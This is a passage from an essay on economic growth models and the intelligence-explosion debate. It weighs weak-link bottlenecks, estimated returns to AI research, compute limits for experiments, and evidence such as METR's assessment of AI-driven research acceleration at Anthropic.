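A more basic reply is that the growth models require research effort, not intelligence, to rise in proportion to computing power, and twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher who wrote *Rebooting the singularity* (2025) with Tom Davidson, defended this assumption in an online exchange about a draft. A critic had objected that doubling a chatbot's thinking time doesn't double the quality of its results, and that two identical systems are worth less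 than two different researchers. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, an imaginary engineer who is one of the best in her field. He argued that a company that hires more engineers has to settle for weaker and weaker ones, while every copy of Ava would be as good as the first, and the copies could retrain and work on different problems.

The critic accepted this for the first few copies. With many more, he expected the company to become a "literal groupthink factory", in which every copy shared Ava's blind spots and nobody disagreed with her. This is a dispute about λ in the idea production function. If φ is 0.2, the loop is above the threshold when λ is 1, but a moderate loss from duplicated thinking could reduce λ to 0.7 and put the loop below it.

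Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, much easier to support and less vulnerable to the philosophers' objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI systems' capabilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. Both replies concede some points to Thorstad about infinite or near-instant growth, and defend an acceleration that doesn't need it.

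## The case that bottlenecks allow only a modest or slow gain

Many economists think the tasks only people can do will hold back everything else, contrary to what most of the explosive results above assume. In their models, AI brings either a one-time gain or an acceleration too gradual for "singularity" to describe it well.

The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger. The failure of these cheap seals destroyed the shuttle in 1986, regardless of the quality of its other parts.

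### The weak-link formula

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the argument precise. Output combines many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite as long as any one task stays scarce.

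Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and that these tasks now account for a share s of all spending. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the factor is 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would make the country about 2% richer. The table gives the factor for other shares and elasticities.

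| Share of spending made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Most of the gain comes from perfecting the last parts of the economy. With σ = 0.5, perfecting the first half adds as much output as the economy produces today, while going from 90% to 99% perfected adds 90 times today's output.

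The 33% row is roughly the case where AI does all the cognitive work, because labour earns about two thirds of GDP and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive tasks. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity at those tasks raises output by less than a fifth. If that gain were spread over a decade, it would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterwards.

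These figures are probably too low for the long run. The formula keeps the output of the other tasks fixed, as if everyone released from the automated tasks did nothing afterwards. If all the released workers and machines could move to the remaining tasks, the exponent would rise to 1/(1 − σ). That squares every number in the σ = 0.5 column, so perfecting half the economy would quadruple output. At σ = 0.3, the gain from automating cognitive work would be 78% instead of 19%. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, but people do change jobs over decades. Either way, the gain is a one-time rise in the level of output.

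A lot depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the average elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3, and more recent studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits for σ because the estimates also reflect firms automating new tasks.

### Spending moves to what resists automation

Weak links slow growth through prices. When something becomes much cheaper, people buy more of it, but with σ below 1 they still spend less on it.

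Suppose that two goods each take half of spending, that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5, and that output of the first rises tenfold while output of the second stays the same. Total output rises by 82%, but the first good becomes so much cheaper that its share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. A good's contribution to growth is roughly its own growth times its share of spending, so a further 20% increase in output of the first good adds less than 2% to total output, compared with about 10% before the change. The faster one part of the economy improves, the less its further improvement adds to total output. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the standard example, because agriculture shrank to a small part of the economy as machines took over ploughing and harvesting.

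Computers have followed the same pattern. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet according to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers are good evidence because they are the closest thing to AI with a long record.

But the share did rise for a while, and it can rise again whenever machines take over new tasks faster than their old tasks get cheaper. Capital's overall share rose from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023. The pace of automation therefore matters as much as σ.

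### Seventy years of automation

To measure that pace, Jones and Tonetti had an AI research tool from OpenAI list tasks that American businesses have always needed, and then estimate what fraction of them machines did at different dates. For the private business sector, the estimates were 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

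This is enough to explain nearly all the growth in what a worker can produce. Each time machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on the rest, and in the model this raises the productivity of labour at a rate of

automation rate/(1 − σ) = 1.7%/0.7 = 2.4% a year

The measured figure is 2.3%. People seem to have become hardly any better at a given task. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing how well college graduates of today and of 1950 could invert matrices without a computer. They also estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, even if existing machines had kept improving at the same pace.

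By the same equation, the remaining human tasks halve about every 40 years at the historical pace. They would have to halve every ten years for automation to deliver 10% growth a year, and every three and a third years for 30% growth. Forecasting 30% growth from automation therefore means expecting machines to take over tasks that quickly, including those in kindergartens and on building sites.

The estimate of the automation rate is uncertain. If the true rate is half the estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which leaves almost no evidence that machines improve faster. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the key weak link in their results.

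### Three futures that look alike until about 2100

Jones and Tonetti then project the model forward with λ = 1 and φ = −2. In the model, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Because research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, automating production also automates discovery.

If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in the March version of the paper is about 3% above its old trend by 2040 and 13% above it by 2060. Growth accelerates throughout, but it has reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. What happens afterwards depends on the last few tasks:

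- If machines can eventually do every task, growth heads towards infinity.
- If people keep 3% of tasks for ever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at them.
- If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth climbs towards 19% a year and stays there.

The model can therefore produce a hard singularity, a level gain or a weak singularity. The three paths are indistinguishable until around 2100, when an explosion would become visible.

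The 19% comes from the formula

growth = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, set at 1% a year, and Φ (capital phi, a different quantity from φ) measures the total strength of the feedback. At Φ = 0.95 the formula gives 19%. At 0.9 it gives 9%, at 0.99 it gives 99%, and at 1 growth explodes. If the population stops growing, long-run growth falls to zero for any Φ below 1. A permanent 19% thus needs a feedback strength just below the threshold as well as a population that never stops growing, which makes it the least believable of the three endings.

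In the January draft, Φ was 1.4, and a rough calculation put infinite income 178 years away. By March, Jones and Tonetti had lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3 and revised their estimate of how fast machines improve. These changes turned the middle case from a hard singularity into a weak one, but lowered the projected gain by 2040 only from 4% to 3%. By the approximation in the March version, Φ exceeds 1 when the automation rate exceeds about 1.75% a year, and the measured rate is 1.7%. We can't use the model to determine which kind of singularity to expect, if any. Its prediction of a slow start is much more robust, although in the January draft a one-off 25% rise in research productivity was enough to increase the gain by 2040 from 4% to 22%.

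The March version also includes a much faster scenario, in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Weak links delay this explosion by about 40 years, roughly the time it takes to automate the last of them, but don't prevent it.

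Jones summed up his view in a May 2026 talk: "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" His updated figures for the fast scenario were 7.3% growth in 2030 and 13% in 2040. He pointed to self-driving cars, which are still spreading two decades after the 2005 race that showed they could work. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he expects the change to take 30 years rather than five.

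Even economists who expect AI to have little effect over the next decade differ on its size. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. Over ten years, these rates would raise productivity by under 1% and about 7%, respectively. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on AI and growth, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, expects modest effects for "a decade or two, anyway".

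### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas reach a similar conclusion from a list of what would have to go right. They readily accept that growth could explode in theory, and say that a souped-up version of a model they teach undergraduates will do it with innocent-looking numbers. Their dispute is with forecasts for the near future, which range from the 10–15% a year suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to economies that double every year in the 2030s. They think such growth requires all of the following:

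1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things it automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology explodes as a result.

They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman on monetary policy. They also think that AI differs from a million new workers added to the economy. A new employee can take over a whole job, including the messy parts, but when an AI system does most of a job, someone still has to do the rest.

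The condition about spending is Baumol's cost disease again. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", where the customer is partly paying for contact with another person. If people want these things and machines can't fully produce them, people will spend a larger share of their money on them as everything else gets cheaper.

Investment matters because machines can multiply only if someone pays for them, and firms won't build robot factories without customers.

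Jones argues that bottlenecks make cyberattacks worse, because breaking one link in a chain can stop everything, while improving one link does little good. Weak links therefore delay the benefits of AI and may speed up the harms. His example is somebody using an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The condition about research seems unnecessary. Explosive technological progress would make double-digit growth easier, but an economy where machines do all the work could grow that fast without new ideas, as in Binder's estimate. The conditions are also far from independent. If they were independent and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%, but if AI quickly automates work everywhere, it has probably automated research too.

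Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Most people would be impressed if we became twice as rich in 15 years, which takes only 4.7% growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich in that time takes 16.6% a year, which over 30 years means a hundredfold rise. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but our sense of what is impressive comes from two centuries of growth at around 2%, so it is weak evidence about whether growth will stay near that rate. Moll and Imas also offer explanations for the high forecasts from AI insiders, including motivated reasoning and a habit of extrapolating from their own surroundings. These could explain why insiders would overestimate growth, but they don't show that the forecasts are too high.

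Moll and Imas have also bet money that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet tests only the most extreme forecasts, because even on the fast path from Jones and Tonetti, growth is still below 10% in 2033. Moll and Imas would therefore win in an economy that was less than 30 years from infinite income.

### Whether automation will stay slow

If weak links mainly cause delay, the key question is how long the delay lasts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the Jones and Tonetti model has nothing particularly "AI" about it. Jones and Tonetti fitted it to more than 40 years of data in which automation was slow, so it predicts slow growth. Coey thinks the last three to five years should change our view of some of the numbers the model treats as fixed.

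One of these is φ, which AI might raise by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and the middle ending would become an explosion. Coey does not estimate how much φ has changed, and admits that the evidence so far is anecdotal.

He also wants a separate feedback loop for AI research, since the model lumps all ideas together. He suggests adding digital workers as a third input next to people and machines, but this would probably change less than he hopes, because the model already lets capital do any task as a perfect substitute for labour. Digital workers would amount to capital that grows and improves unusually fast. They would help enormously with cognitive tasks but very little with physical ones such as wiring a house.

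Eighteen days after Coey's essay, Jones and Tonetti published the version with the fast scenario. That version addresses his complaint about speed but still has no separate loop for AI.

Coey's other main suggestion is that firms will aim innovation at the bottlenecks because that is most profitable. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, made the same point in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy. Clancy asked whether firms have always had this incentive. Wages have risen for a century, which makes automation more profitable, and spending on research has risen too, yet growth has stayed at 2%.

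Clancy illustrated this with a simple model. In it, inventing things requires many tasks, and each task takes 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who did those tasks can do the extra work on the remaining ones, and growth stays constant. Growth speeds up only if automation becomes much faster or complete.

Clancy is right that incentives alone won't speed up automation, since the historical rate already reflects them, so something has to make them easier to act on. Besiroglu answered that each past machine automated a small piece of production and required expensive reorganisation around it, while an AI system with the full range of human abilities could take over many tasks at once. Computing power, which people can buy, could also replace much of the human ingenuity that automation used to need. That would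 be a real break with the past, but it assumes AI systems that can do nearly everything, which is the point in dispute.

He also argued that output could rise by a factor of ten to a hundred even if AI could never do 25% of tasks. Under the weak-link formula, if all the released workers move to the remaining quarter of tasks, output rises 7-fold at σ = 0.3, 16-fold at 0.5 and about 100-fold at 0.7. His claim therefore requires a σ of at least 0.4, which is above the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer but within the range of published estimates. A 16-fold gain over 20 years would add about 15% a year to growth, but the extra growth would end once output reached its new level.

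Simulations in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* similarly show that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. The simulations' default setting corresponds to σ of about 0.6. At that value, automating 30% of tasks multiplies output by about 2.5 in the weak-link formula. That would sustain 20% growth for between four and five years, so a short burst of very fast growth doesn't require a singularity of any kind.

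In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to one of Jones's talks, Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is nearly right, because if machines do every task, the economy can expand all of them by building more machines, whatever σ is. But a new bottleneck that expands slowly, such as energy, would make σ matter again, and Bayesian Investor expects limits of that kind after 2030.

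The post forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, and attributes almost the whole difference to robots. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. The evidence for this is thinner than for software. The post extends METR's trend for tasks done on computers to physical work, and cites two research projects on robot dexterity. The forecast may turn out to be right, but rapid progress in writing code is weak evidence of how soon a robot will be able to calm a confused patient at night.

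The network model of research sectors does little to settle the dispute, because its main results do not account for bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively rules it out.

### Denial and delay

Few of these sceptics deny that a weak singularity will happen. Jones and Tonetti expect it to come later, and on their fast path something much more dramatic is delayed by only a few decades. Moll and Imas say they aren't arguing about 2080 or 2100. Clancy thought AI would very likely raise growth, and saw a 10–20% chance that growth would run at ten times its past rate for at least a decade, while Besiroglu put that chance at 65%. The estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel cover only a single decade, so nothing follows from them about later ones.

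To deny the acceleration, rather than predict a delay, one must assume that some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti offer candidates: helping an elderly patient with dementia through a bad night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate deal, and playing professional sports. They claim only that people will probably do these for at least several decades, which for most of the list is another argument for delay. Rewiring a building, for example, is a hard engineering problem that engineers may solve. But sports audiences want to watch people, and better robots would not change that, so tasks like this are the best basis for expecting a permanent bottleneck.

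Even then, the gain in output would be huge. If machines went from doing 81% of tasks to 97% and stopped there, the weak-link formula with σ = 0.3 implies that output per worker would rise about 14-fold, equal to about 130 years of growth at 2% a year. Several generations could live through that rise without being able to tell that it would end.

It is also doubtful that a permanent bottleneck in output would hold back technology. The model assumes that producing anything requires every task, but making steel or designing chips doesn't require footballers. If research and manufacturing could do without the tasks that stay human, both could keep accelerating while people spent nearly all their money on care, teaching and entertainment provided by other people. Measured growth in output would then fall towards 0.5% a year, even during a weak singularity in technology.

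## Is AI speeding up its own improvement enough?

If weak links only delay faster growth, AI research should be the first field to overcome them. Most of the work is done on computers, by people who also build the tools. AI systems already do a large share of this work at the leading laboratories. People still disagree about whether this feedback puts AI research above the threshold, λ + φ = 1, and about whether the recent speed-up is a single step or the start of a continuing acceleration.

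### Estimating the return to research

Nobody can observe λ and φ directly, but when people do the research, λ/(1 − φ) equals a technology's steady growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio, the return to research, is the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. Many authors call it r, but earlier equations used r for λ + φ. The two quantities differ, but one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does.

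*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the usual historical baseline, compares research effort with results for crops, medicines, computer chips and the whole US economy. It finds that sustaining the same percentage growth takes more and more researchers. For the economy as a whole, the growth produced by a given research effort has halved about every 13 years.

Ideas are getting harder to find in both hardware and the economy, but only the economy is below the threshold. Halperin's figures for diminishing returns are 0.2 for hardware and 3 for the economy. The return to research is the reciprocal of these figures, so it is 5 for hardware and one third for the economy.

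AI software lies somewhere between them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares its own estimate, in the last row, with earlier ones.

| What improved | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (another estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
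| AI's efficiency at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates are slightly above 1, and most ranges include values both above and below it. The model's outcome depends heavily on the return. If λ is 1 and software efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research, the model reaches infinity in 18 months at a return of 2.52 and in about 14 years at 1.07. At 0.45, growth fades away.

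Much of the uncertainty is about which research inputs to count. The estimate of 1.07 is the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, divided by the growth rate of staff at the leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year, with both converted to continuous rates. Including the computing power that researchers use for experiments lowers the estimated return to 0.8, because research inputs have then grown faster. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector instead raises it to more than 4, because their number has grown by only about 23% a year.

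These estimates are also based on human researchers, and copies of an AI system might duplicate one another's work more than people do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from experiments that running more agents in parallel helps a lot with speed but much less with harder problems. If duplication lowered λ from 1 to 0.7 and φ stayed the same, the return would fall from 1.07 to 0.75. Naam's finding is less of a problem for the many parts of AI research that consist of separate, fairly routine experiments, where a laboratory needs to get more done in the same time.

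### When efficiency is not enough

In a model with a single return to research, a better AI system is equivalent to more of the same researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead uses separate returns for capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, meaning the amount of work each unit of compute does on those tasks.

The loop sustains itself only if both returns are above 1. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. Laboratories have to spread the same chips over more work if AI learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient.

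The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table. The capability return is based on METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The paper infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. The capability return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, if only the part of this progress due to better software is counted.

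In simulations that draw every input at random from its plausible range, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion and puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

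The capability figure is uncertain. The paper uses only 15 tasks of more than four hours to estimate how research work is spread over long tasks. The longest of these took people 18.5 hours, but research projects often take months, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

### What one more point of capability buys

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and ask what happens when the score rises by one point.

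The feedback loop between AI and AI research sustains itself if each one-point rise in an AI system's score increases research output by at least 15%. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1, and 15% more research eventually makes software about 15% more efficient. Past scores suggest that an efficiency gain of this size raises the score by another point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made research at least 15% more productive.

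The speedup reported so far falls short of this. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They add that research output rises by less than researchers' productivity, because research also needs compute. If labour makes up a third of research inputs, as estimates of laboratories' spending suggest, and input shares stay constant, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raises research output by 59%. That is about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop requires.

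In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam similarly concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model. By their calculation, his range would mean that AI raised research output by roughly 30–65% over those 16 points.

Naam's other evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real research. OpenAI published data on how often its models finished internal research tasks without human help during the first seven months of 2026. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. This gap is a good reason to distrust the time horizons measured on benchmarks, but it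 matters less for how fast the horizons grow. If the horizon on real tasks were always one-twelfth of the horizon on tests, both would double equally fast.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. By one recent estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1, and each point would have to add only about 7% to research output. The generous figure of 9% would exceed that threshold, though the more realistic 3% would not. In July, two of the paper's authors wrote for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

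An average over 16 points may also understate the gain from the latest point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and included unreleased models.

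The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. People still direct the research, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

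If compute kept growing at the same rate, better software must account for the whole speedup, so software progress must have sped up by more than the overall factor of 1.9. Software would now be improving 2.8 times as fast as before if it had supplied half of earlier progress, or 2.1 times as fast if it had supplied four fifths.

The first case is closer to the estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to better software and the rest to more compute.

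The METR finding is weakest in how it divides credit between AI and people, because a good human idea can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason step by step made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four capability measures. That change coincided with new training methods and more compute for each answer. Anthropic also credited the unusually large gains of Claude Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people responsible.

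Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details could help other companies go faster.

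In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If labour is a third of research inputs, making researchers 12 times as productive raises research output only 2.3-fold, which is easier to reconcile with a 1.9-fold speed-up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has crossed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a demanding condition, because it requires a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger and rounds of development that keep getting shorter,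 as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises.

### Other evidence

OpenAI's data on its research tasks show little sign of rapid improvement in what AI can do alone. According to Naam, the results for July were close to the average for the first seven months of the year. Failures on short tasks also add up. A model with an 86% chance of completing each task of under 15 minutes would complete a project of 20 such tasks without help only 5% of the time. People still have to notice the failures and fix them.

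At Anthropic, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none entirely on its own, according to a company chart cited by Naam. Its research decisions seem to be improving, though. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models. AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging.

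The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't show that AI research is below the threshold, since ideas are also getting harder to find in chip research. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that compute keeps getting cheaper while wages don't, so a rise in spending is hard to convert into a rise in research effort.

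### How all of this can be true

A laboratory can automate much of its research and double its rate of progress without having a self-sustaining loop. If each gain leads to a further gain half as large, the loop doubles the effect of improvements from outside it, such as new staff or chips. Progress then runs at twice its old rate as long as those outside inputs keep growing, and slows down if they stop growing.

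A loop that returns a fifth of each gain speeds up progress by 25%. METR's 1.9-fold acceleration would need a loop that returns a little under half of each gain, while Naam's estimate implies a return of between a tenth and a fifth. He and METR disagree about the loop's strength, but if the new pace holds steady, both estimates are below the self-sustaining level.

The new pace may not hold steady, though. Suppose AI had raised research effort by a factor of 1.9 overnight and then added nothing more. With λ = 1, φ = 0 and other research inputs tripling each year, software would at first improve 1.9 times as fast as before. That factor would fall to 1.2 after a year and 1.06 after two. Growth would return to its old rate, leaving only a level gain. At the other extreme, the loop could be getting stronger with each new model, in which case the factor is still rising and 1.9 is only its latest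 value.

AI can be a major factor in every gain and still leave the pace of progress unchanged. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep progress steady, and AI may be supplying much of that extra effort.

Measures of automation can therefore rise much faster than progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Few people would claim research has sped up eightfold. Anthropic says it has not yet reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system fully designing its own successor.

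Software is only one part of the network that Davidson and colleagues model. If software alone doesn't provide enough feedback, better chips and higher output could supply the rest, though much more slowly.

### Compute for experiments

Extra AI researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, even a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

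In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that more researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest current models, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no number of extra researchers can make up for missing experiments.

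The two results differ because the largest models keep growing, so a given stock of chips can run fewer full-scale experiments over time. Which result applies depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. If they do, better software also eases the shortage of chips, because it lets researchers run more small experiments on the ones they have.

Past gains in AI efficiency seem to have depended heavily on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as training runs get larger.

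This is a serious problem for the estimates of the return to research, which come from years when training compute was growing four- to fivefold annually. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A passes T, further improvements to the algorithms add nothing until somebody builds more chips. A return above 1 in the historical data would then not guarantee a self-sustaining loop on fixed hardware.

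Some kinds of software also have little room to improve. If a program already uses chips at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double that. And if training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, reducing one's compute use to zero only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts that are easy to test until the other parts limit progress.

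So far, limited compute does not seem to have stopped the acceleration at Anthropic. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share can't keep growing at that rate for long, because it can't exceed 100%.

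### Choosing a scale

The scale used to measure capability doesn't affect whether the loop sustains itself. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, capability points appear once as a result of better software and once as a cause of more research, so they cancel out. Doubling the size of a point would double both the research each point brings and the efficiency needed to achieve it.

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the measure. Each point on the Epoch index stands for roughly the same percentage increase in compute, so a steady rise in points means exponential growth in the compute that a model is worth. According to the METR result, this growth rate has nearly doubled. Epoch's rule of thumb is that five points double the time horizon, so the time horizon should also double in about half the time. However, the fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison showed no acceleration.

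METR relied on Anthropic's private version of the index, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speed-up comes from the choice of tests. An index weighted towards coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, would show a speed-up sooner than one weighted more towards judgement.

### Telling a step from a continuing acceleration

METR compared the pace of progress before October 2025 with the average pace since. This comparison can't distinguish a single increase in pace from a continuing acceleration, but it can help rule out a level gain, meaning a one-off jump followed by progress at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone could fit such a pattern, with the jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Including the unreleased models makes that much harder to believe and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about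 1.9.

Detecting a continuing acceleration requires knowing whether the pace has kept rising since October 2025. The data are too noisy to tell yet, because the estimate for the whole year ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, but another year of data would help. The pace will stay near 1.9 times the old one if the loop keeps returning a little under half of each gain, and will approach 3.3 times if that share rises to 70%. The comparison has to include unreleased models and adjust for changes in the growth of compute.

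Laboratories could learn more quickly by randomly assigning successive models to research teams and measuring how much each new model adds to research output. They could then see whether the gain per point is climbing towards 15%. In surveys at Anthropic, reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If researchers' productivity carried over fully into research output, the two models would have to be within about five points of each other to meet the 15% condition. If labour is a third of research inputs, they would have to be within two points.

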